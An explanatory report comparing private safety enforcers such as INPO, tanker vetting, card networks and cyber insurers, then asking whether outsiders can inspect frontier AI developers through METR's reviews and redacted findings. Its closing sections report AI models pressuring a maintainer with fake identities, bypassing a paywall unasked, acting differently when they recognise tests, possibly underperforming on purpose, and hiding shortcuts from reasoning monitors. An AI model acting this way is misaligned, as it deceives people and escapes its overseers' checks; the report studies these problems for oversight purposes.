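### Excluding the wrong firm

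A counterparty that always carries out its threat will sometimes exclude a firm that has done nothing wrong. These mistakes also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose an inspector sometimes reports neglect on a well-kept ship, with probability e. By doing the maintenance, the owner reduces the chance of a bad report from d to e, but not to zero. The owner then complies when

C < (d − e) × x × G

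In the original tanker example, d and x were both 0.5, G was $3 million and maintenance cost $0.4 million. If e is 0.3, maintenance reduces the owner's expected penalty by $0.3 million instead of $0.75 million. This is less than the cost of maintenance, so the owner stops maintaining the ship.

The oil company could respond by refusing every ship with a bad report. With x at 1, maintenance would save the owner $0.6 million in expected penalties, enough to make it worthwhile, but the company would turn away 30 percent of well-kept ships. If it instead refused a ship only when a second, independent inspector also reported neglect, the chance of refusal would be 25 percent for a neglected ship and 9 percent for a well-kept one. Maintenance would then save the owner $0.48 million, which is still more than it costs. A second inspection can therefore reduce the harm that a firm threat does to innocent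 firms, as long as the company acts when both inspectors report neglect.

Firms need a second opinion more when exclusion lasts longer. An owner who loses a charter because of a mistaken SIRE report can answer the findings and arrange another inspection. A merchant wrongly placed on MATCH usually has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to correct the entry, and a small online shop could close before that happens. Mastercard could reduce this risk by letting merchants appeal to someone independent of the acquirer, as shipowners can when they dispute a club's premium.

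INPO was too cautious at Peach Bottom. By June 1986 it had given the plant two bad evaluations a year apart, and the NRC had independently reached much the same conclusion, so INPO had little risk of punishing a well-run plant. But the reactors kept running for another nine months, until the General Electric engineers went to the NRC.

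## How much does private enforcement reduce accidents?

American nuclear plants and the world's oil tankers have become much safer since the 1970s. Private enforcers may have helped, but over the same period governments tightened their rules and equipment improved. The best way to separate these effects would be to compare similar firms with and without a private enforcer. That is rarely possible, because INPO covers every American nuclear plant and the P&I clubs cover most large ships.

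### Nuclear plants

One measure of safety is the number of automatic scrams, in which a reactor's protection system abruptly shuts it down. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that scrams put extreme stress on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. According to INPO, a typical plant had six a year in the early 1980s. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* reports that the average reactor had 0.64 in 1999 and 0.29 in 2008. The rate therefore fell by about 95 percent between the early 1980s and 2008. Significant events, such as failures of safety equipment, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*.

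Accounts of the improvement tend to credit the writer's own side. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists federal changes, including at least two resident inspectors at every site and immediate reporting of serious events. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) gives insurers a large share of the credit. None of these accounts estimates how many accidents each change prevented.

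The timing of the safety improvement in the 1980s doesn't show how much INPO contributed either, because the NRC's post-1979 reforms began at almost the same time. Thaggard's *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* reports that safety improved more in the 1990s than after 2000, and that 32 of the 51 measures NRC researchers examined showed no clear trend. Thaggard suggests that federal rules, such as one requiring plants to cope with a total loss of AC power, may explain the gains. INPO operated in both periods, so its presence alone can't explain why progress slowed, although the industry may have made the easiest improvements first.

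Utilities also had their own reasons to avoid scrams. At the prices used earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales each day it is shut down. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested whether commercial incentives mattered by comparing the roughly half of American reactors that price-regulated utilities sold to independent power producers with those that were not sold. Safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai 2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller and less significant effect.

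Some statistical evidence suggests that federal scrutiny helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took 1 percent longer to review later had about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events per month. The result held up under many statistical controls, but reactors with long reviews may have differed in other ways. For example, a reactor still awaiting its licence at the time of the Three Mile Island accident probably opened later and with newer equipment.

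Fewer scrams also don't guarantee a lower risk of catastrophe. Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese reactors had some of the lowest scram rates in the world. Those rates reflected how smoothly the plants ran from day to day, but were little help in judging whether their sea walls were high enough.

INPO probably prevented some accidents, because its evaluators found problems that plants then fixed. But the evidence can't show whether INPO accounts for a tenth of the improvement in safety or half of it.

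### Tankers

ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) provides the longest record of tanker spills. ITOPF, which advises on spill response, counts accidental spills of at least seven tonnes and excludes those caused by acts of war.

| Period | Spills a year | Spills over 700 tonnes a year | Tonnes spilt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 24.5 | 319,500 |
| 1980s | 45.4 | 9.4 | 117,500 |
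| 1990s | 35.8 | 7.7 | 113,400 |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 3.2 | 19,600 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 1.8 | 16,400 |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 7,000 |

The number of spills is a better guide than the tonnage, which one accident can distort. The *Sanchi*, which sank off Shanghai in 2018, accounts for about 70 percent of all the oil spilt in the 2010s.

Vetting by oil companies can't explain much of the largest fall in big spills, which came between the 1970s and the 1980s. The companies were only beginning to vet independent owners' ships then, and they did not share inspection reports until 1993. Governments had also agreed on new rules for tanker design and on separate shipping lanes in busy waters. The oil trade shrank in the early 1980s too, so tankers made fewer voyages.

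Vetting is a more plausible cause of the next large fall, from 7.7 big spills a year in the 1990s to 3.2 in the 2000s. Oil shipments were growing by then, so reduced trade can't explain it. But other changes may also have contributed. The United States had passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The law raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding could breach the outer hull without releasing oil. International rules soon required double hulls too, and governments sped up the removal of single-hulled tankers after the *Erika* sank. Satellite navigation also became common during this period.

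*The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) estimated that a double hull reduces the average spill from a tanker accident by 62 percent. This can reduce the number of spills in ITOPF's records as well as their size, because an accident that would once have spilt ten tonnes may now spill less than seven and drop out of the count.

The best sign that inspections helped is ITOPF's finding that the share of spills caused by hull failure dropped significantly after the 1990s. Surveyors and vetting inspectors look for the corrosion that causes such failures, and a second hull does little to stop a badly corroded ship from breaking up. But phasing out single-hulled tankers also removed many of the oldest ships, so there would have been fewer hull failures even without more careful inspections.

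Studies of individual ships could in principle separate these causes, but oil companies don't publish their inspection reports or vetting decisions. Port inspections are public, and researchers have used them to study classification societies. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) analysed about 26,500 inspections around the Indian Ocean. A ship's age accounted for about 40 percent of the differences in how likely inspectors were to detain it, and its classification society accounted for nearly a third. The choice of society is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't show that strict societies make ships safer, because owners of bad ships may seek out lenient ones.

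The spill record has not improved since the 2010s. There were six big spills in 2024, the most in any year since 1997. ITOPF doesn't name the ships, so its data can't show whether the growth of the shadow fleet is to blame. The 2024 count could also be due to chance. Big spills have averaged two a year since 2010, and at that rate there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the 16 years would have six or more.

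### Card data

The evidence on card security mostly measures whether firms follow the standard, rather than whether fewer thefts happen. Compliance is low. Only 11.1 percent of the companies in a Verizon study fully complied in 2013, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). Full compliance rose to 55.4 percent in 2016, fell to 27.9 percent in 2019, partly recovered, and then fell to 14.3 percent in 2023, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). Verizon sells security assessments, and its figures come from interim checks it makes before a client's formal yearly assessment.

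These figures make card security look worse than it is, because an organisation that misses a single control counts as non-compliant. In 2023 the average organisation was missing only 4.5 percent of the controls. The sample is also small, since the 2023 percentages match a group of 63 organisations, nine of which were fully compliant. Verizon attributes some of that year's decline to preparations for a new version of the standard.

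Only 28.6 percent of companies were still compliant a year after passing a PCI assessment, according to Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Organizations Fall Out of PCI Compliance a Year Later* (2015). If they lapsed at a steady rate, about 10 percent of those still complying stopped each month, twice the faster rate in the earlier example. An acquirer relying on six-month-old certificates would therefore be wrong about nearly half its merchants, though many of their lapses would be minor.

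Verizon (2017) reported that none of the organisations whose card thefts it had investigated was fully compliant with the data standard at the time. But nearly half of organisations weren't fully compliant in its ordinary interim checks in 2016, and investigators look much more thoroughly after a theft. There is stronger evidence for chip cards, since counterfeit fraud fell sharply once the networks made shops with old terminals pay for it. That drop is better evidence for the effect of chips and shifting losses than for the effect of the data standard.

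### The dispute over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made an influential case for insurers as regulators. They argue that insurers often know more about accidents than government agencies do, and that an insurer that demands pointless precautions loses customers to its competitors. Insurers can also offer a discount for a precaution instead of requiring it, so that only firms for which it is worthwhile will take it.

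In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so Lojack also protects other people's cars. A driver has no reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer covering many of those cars does, and insurers often gave a 20 percent discount for installing Lojack. The argument is weaker when many insurers compete, because an insurer with a tenth of the market keeps only about a tenth of the savings from thefts prevented on other people's cars.

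Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers seldom reduce accidents below the level there would have been without insurance. In their view, most of what looks like regulation by insurers only limits the moral hazard that insurance creates. Suppose a group of factories would have 10 fires a year uninsured, and 13 once insurance makes their owners careless. If the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 11, they have prevented two fires, but there is still one more than there would have been without insurance.

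Trout accepts this test and asks when insurers are likely to pass it. In Trout's view, insurance can do the most good where firms were taking too little care without it. A company with $50 million in assets that could cause $500 million of damage is partly judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay everything it might owe. It can lose only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that. An insurer that covers the full $500 million has ten times as much at stake, so it may demand precautions the company would never have taken alone. If the policy covers only $50 million, the insurer has no more at stake than the company had, and the company now has less at stake than before.

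Both sides cite workplace injuries as evidence. American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault in the 1910s, and most employers bought insurance. Trout credits this system with halving injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But injury rates fell more than a decade after many of the laws passed, and machinery and the kinds of work people did were changing too. Price Fishback (1987) found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose after states adopted such laws. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where supervisors rarely saw them, so owners may have found it cheaper to pay claims than to enforce safe practices.

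Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's own injuries, especially at large firms. A stronger effect at large firms makes sense because their records contain more information. If 2 percent of workers are injured each year, a firm with 10 workers has one injury every five years on average, so an insurer can't easily tell whether a year without injuries reflects care or luck. A firm with 5,000 workers has about 100 injuries a year, so an insurer can detect even a modest improvement.

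### Monitoring drivers

Car insurance provides some of the clearest evidence that an insurer can change behaviour. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a device to record their driving for a limited period. Drivers who agreed could earn a discount on later premiums if they drove well.

Careful drivers were more likely to sign up for monitoring, so simply comparing monitored drivers with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect. Jin and Vasserman therefore also looked at how the same drivers' claims changed after monitoring ended, and used unmonitored drivers to account for changes that would have happened anyway. They estimate that drivers were 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them.

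Monitoring therefore reduced accidents among people who were already insured, but the study doesn't compare them with uninsured people. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) came closer to that comparison by studying American states that made car insurance compulsory. They found that the laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers but increased traffic deaths, which they attributed to moral hazard. The two findings are compatible, since ordinary car insurance may make people drive less carefully and close monitoring by an insurer may undo some or all of the harm.

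The monitoring programme was also voluntary, and most drivers did not join. Safety at a nuclear plant is much harder to record than hard braking, but utilities can't opt out of INPO's evaluations and remain members.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data theft, ransomware and other attacks on computer systems. It grew after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when their personal information had been stolen, which led to lawsuits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would discover which precautions worked and give discounts for them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

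Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen. Most insurers base a company's premium on its revenue and industry and take little account of its security. Suppose a company expects $80,000 a year in insured losses and could halve them by spending $30,000 on security. If its premium stays the same, the insurer saves $40,000 and the company is out $30,000, so the company has no financial reason to spend the money.

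Insurers priced this way partly because they could not tell how secure their customers were. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used encryption even if the encryption was set up badly. CSIS notes that the market matured over about 20 years without building a way to verify such answers.

Insurers also lacked good data on losses. Companies left many attacks unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and forced them to raise premiums sharply.

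The prospect of lawsuits made the data worse. Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack because people suing the policyholder could obtain them. According to Trout, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop the investigating firm from sharing its findings even with the company that was attacked, to avoid leaving written evidence of negligence. The company may then pay less in court but never learn how the intruders got in. At INPO, by contrast, confidentiality encourages people to admit problems to someone who can get them fixed.

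Trout replies that insurers have learned from these failures. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for a yearly questionnaire. They have also largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and software that monitors each computer for signs of intrusion. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

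Neither source shows that the requirements reduced attacks, and insurers weren't alone in making them: the card networks' standard expanded its multi-factor authentication rules in 2016. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023) compared customers' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication throughout were about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, while those that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely. Careful companies tend to take many precautions at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of each, but it suggests that multi-factor authentication, the best-known requirement, may not be the most useful.

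Insurers can also find out too late that a customer ignored a requirement. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers said it learned only after the attack that the company, which had claimed to use multi-factor authentication on its servers, used it only on its firewall. The two agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. The case may have frightened other companies into answering insurers' questions more carefully.

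Trout also argues that insurers can price a new risk with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' estimate roughly right, but that depends on what counts as serious. Five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in a worldwide total of about 20,000 years of reactor operation. That is one meltdown for every 4,000 years, which is closer to the government's figure. An accurate average would be enough to keep an insurer solvent, but the insurer would also need to tell careful customers from careless ones to give customers a reason to improve.

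### The state as backstop

The most obvious way governments support private enforcers is by punishing firms that ignore them. Plant operators took INPO's warnings more seriously because the NRC could close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. Rees described the NRC as a gorilla in the closet, because INPO could rely on the threat of NRC action without often having to use it.

The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. At first it had no independent inspections and no serious penalties for members that ignored its rules. Unlike INPO, it covered only part of its industry, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without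 Sanctions*, found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly, so a shared fear of public anger was evidently not enough to make the programme work.

Governments can also force firms to reveal information that private enforcers need. Trout argues that laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches made it harder for them to hide attacks, so insurers put more effort into preventing harm. But the United States did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's law on data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that officials wasted much of that time waiting for insurers to collect the data.

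Governments may have to pay for losses that insurers won't cover. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the September 11, 2001 attacks, then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required that cover before lending, so large construction projects stalled until the government agreed to share future losses. Cyber insurers have asked for similar help, because a flaw in one widely used system could harm thousands of their customers at once. So far, many have instead excluded attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure.

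Government coverage of the largest losses can weaken enforcement. If the government pays for every loss above $1 billion, an insurer and its customer both have less reason to prevent a $10 billion accident. The government can limit the problem by demanding safety standards or inspections in return, but it then has to judge whether those standards are good enough, which is much of the work it hoped to leave to insurers.

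### Comparing the regimes

The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence so far. They describe each regime's usual position, so they don't show differences within a regime, such as those between a corner shop and Target.

| Regime | Leverage | Observability | Loss share | Credible threat to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators (INPO and NEIL) | **High.** The law requires property cover, and only NEIL sells it. | **High.** Specialists visit regularly, and plants send data every month. | **High.** Utilities own NEIL, and one accident can damage the whole industry. | **Low.** INPO relies on smaller penalties, and at Peach Bottom it was the NRC that acted. |
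| P&I clubs | **Medium.** Ships need cover, but owners can try another club or an outside insurer. | **Medium.** Clubs send their own surveyors but also rely on societies that owners choose. | **Medium.** Clubs pay most of an ordinary claim but little of a catastrophic one. | **Medium.** Clubs can refuse renewal, but their rules make a high quote more attractive. |
| Oil companies vetting tankers | **Medium.** Buyers share reports, but the shadow trade ignores them. | **High.** Oil companies choose the inspectors, and reports are recent, though the *Erika* passed. | **Medium.** Treaties usually protect charterers from damages, but the public blames them. | **High.** Refusing one voyage is cheap when other ships are available. |
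| Card networks | **High.** Few shops can do without Visa or Mastercard. | **Low.** Merchants choose their assessors or assess themselves, and compliance lapses quickly. | **Low.** Banks and merchants bear most losses, though networks can decide which of them pays. | **Medium.** Networks can exclude small merchants easily but large ones only at great cost. |
| Cyber insurers | **Low.** Cover is usually optional, and many insurers compete to sell it. | **Low, but improving.** Scans now supplement questionnaires, but they miss much of what happens inside a company. | **Medium.** Insurers pay claims but cap their cover and exclude some catastrophes. | **Medium.** Many now refuse customers without basic controls, but a rival may accept them. |

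## Can an outsider tell whether a frontier AI developer is operating safely?

To enforce a safety norm on a frontier AI developer, a counterparty would need to know at least five things: which dangerous tasks the developer's models can do, whether its safeguards work, how well it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how its staff use unreleased models, and whether it follows its own published policies. Anyone who pays for access to a released model can test parts of the first two, but almost everything else happens inside the company.

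| What a counterparty needs to know | What an outsider can see | What only the developer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | How released models perform on tests | What unreleased models can do, and what released ones can do without safeguards |
| Safeguards | Whether a released model refuses harmful requests | Gaps in monitoring, and how staff deal with suspicious users |
| Security of the weights | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public | Access controls, logs and the results of practice break-ins |
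| Internal use of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Which models staff use, what the models may do, and what has gone wrong |
| Following its own policies | The text of the policies | Whether staff ran the promised tests and acted on the results |

Poor security is especially hard to notice. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so even the developer may not know about the theft, and the thief can then run the model without its safeguards. Visa and Mastercard could at least see suspicious payments after thieves stole card numbers from Heartland.

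### Company reports and ratings

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover several models, including some it uses only internally. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter (a classifier) that was part of its protection against chemical and biological misuse.

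The disclosure is evidence of the company's candour. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed much that it did not have to, though his favourable view assumed that it wasn't leaving out the worst. But Anthropic took a long time to notice the gap, and company reports can't reveal a fault that the company hasn't found. INPO's evaluators, by contrast, look for faults that a plant's staff have missed.

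Two sets of rules now require more disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the redactions. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but does not require an outside audit.

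The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on outside checks. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models and normally have independent evaluators test the model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

Under both sets of rules, the most revealing material goes to a government in confidence. An insurer could ask for copies as a condition of cover, much as NEIL gets INPO's evaluations. Without that condition, the insurer sees only the public material.

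Ratings condense the public material into a grade. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades developers partly on a survey they fill in themselves, which includes questions about their whistleblowing policies. No company scored higher than a C+ in its Winter 2025 index. The grades may embarrass a company into writing a policy it lacks, but they can't show whether an engineer who used the policy would keep their job. They therefore have some of the same weakness as the questionnaires that small merchants complete about their own card security.

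### Outside testers

Some developers let outsiders test their models before release or examine their internal systems. The best-known tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Updates*, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. That spring, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

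It is less clear what happens after such a finding. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, in a link to its earlier coverage, that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. By contrast, an oil company that learns of faults on a tanker can refuse the ship until the owner fixes them.

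Outside tests can also reveal conduct few people would have thought to ask about. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. But testers see only the models and situations they have access to. On an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Outsiders know this because Axios reported it and Anthropic confirmed the report.

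METR also reviews companies' own claims about risk. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. It warned at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR again worked from an unredacted report, on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026).

METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's argument rested substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the full survey. An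 outsider with only the public report would therefore have struggled to make METR's criticism.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed inspection so far lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Faster improvement leaves a developer less time to discover what each model can do and to prepare safeguards.

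METR described its access to Anthropic as unprecedented. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A counterparty might want to verify promises about that division.

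METR's inspection took about 27 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. INPO's visit to Nine Mile Point took about 40 person-weeks, with 20 evaluators on site for two weeks. METR spent about two thirds as much effort on one question as INPO spent on an entire plant, and still ended with a wide range of answers.

METR's best guess, which not all of its staff shared, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main statistical estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps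 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

Even so, the inspection revealed evidence that the pace of AI progress had increased, which outsiders had largely missed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Well-informed people had also underestimated the speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

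#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

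The reason for withholding these details is plausible. A rival AI developer could gain a great deal from knowing which training method worked, and if that rival is less careful, publishing the details could make the world less safe. Ship inspectors hardly ever face this problem, because a rival shipowner gains nothing from knowing how thick a tanker's steel is. However, an AI developer with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and the public would have no way to tell the difference.

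To guard against this, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Redactions don't always matter much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

Redactions in a public report are less of an obstacle for a counterparty than for other outsiders. INPO's reports are also secret, but NEIL can use them to set premiums. An insurer could use METR's full findings in a similar way if it received them under a confidentiality agreement, though the developer would have to trust it not to pass them to a competitor it also insured.

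#### The August report

METR's second finding concerned Anthropic's August risk report, which was already public. In it, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. Using data in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

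According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between "just under two" and "not yet two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. On her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

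METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

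METR found that Anthropic's public report had left out doubts that appeared in the private one, on a question where they mattered. It did not catch Anthropic hiding a dangerous model, but it is still useful for an inspector to be able to find such omissions. METR could do so only because it had both versions.

The episode also shows that such a threshold would be hard to write into an insurance contract, because the two sides could not agree on whether it had been crossed as easily as they could agree that a fire door was missing. If an insurer could cancel cover once progress reached twice the old rate, they could spend months arguing over an estimate whose confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

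#### How independent was METR?

METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, then received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

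Anthropic couldn't use a fee to influence METR the way plants in Gujarat once could influence their auditors. But METR can inspect only companies that invite it.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Several companies have also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Licensing private verifiers, as some have proposed, would make such arrangements less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

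### Why a model is harder to inspect than a ship

An inspection of an AI model goes out of date much faster than a survey of a ship's hull. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on July 15 appeared 113 days later. If progress really was running at twice the old rate, Anthropic had by then made progress that would once have taken more than seven months. Tests also go out of date. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, its best tests of research ability had become saturated, with models scoring so highly that the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

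Inspectors can't learn much from the accident record because severe AI accidents are too rare. If five developers had each operated for three years without a catastrophe, they would have 15 years of combined experience. Even if each developer had an 18 percent chance of catastrophe every year, a clean record would still happen about one time in twenty. Nuclear insurers, by contrast, can draw on about 20,000 years of reactor operation. Early AI experience may also be a poor guide to current risk, because models from three years ago could do much less.

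Small incidents are more common and could serve as warning signs, as generator failures do at nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers know a good deal about how a minor fault can lead to a serious accident, but nobody yet knows whether an AI developer whose models often bypass paywalls is more likely to lose control of a model.

Testing covers only a tiny share of what people do with a general-purpose model. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 representative conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Customers who hold 10 million conversations a day would see it about 100 times daily. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on situations that seem risky, but they have to think of them first.

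A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory conditions and switched on the full emissions controls, so the cars passed the test but polluted heavily on the road. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

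INPO tests control-room crews with simulated emergencies, but this method works less well for AI models. An inspector looking for dangerous capabilities worries that the model will deliberately underperform, which is much easier than faking the competence a crew has to show.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so an inspector can read it for signs of bad intent. This would be a large advantage over inspecting a ship's crew if the reasoning reliably matched what the model did.

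*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run that went wrong. Developers often penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, such as finding a way to pass a test without doing the task. In this run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

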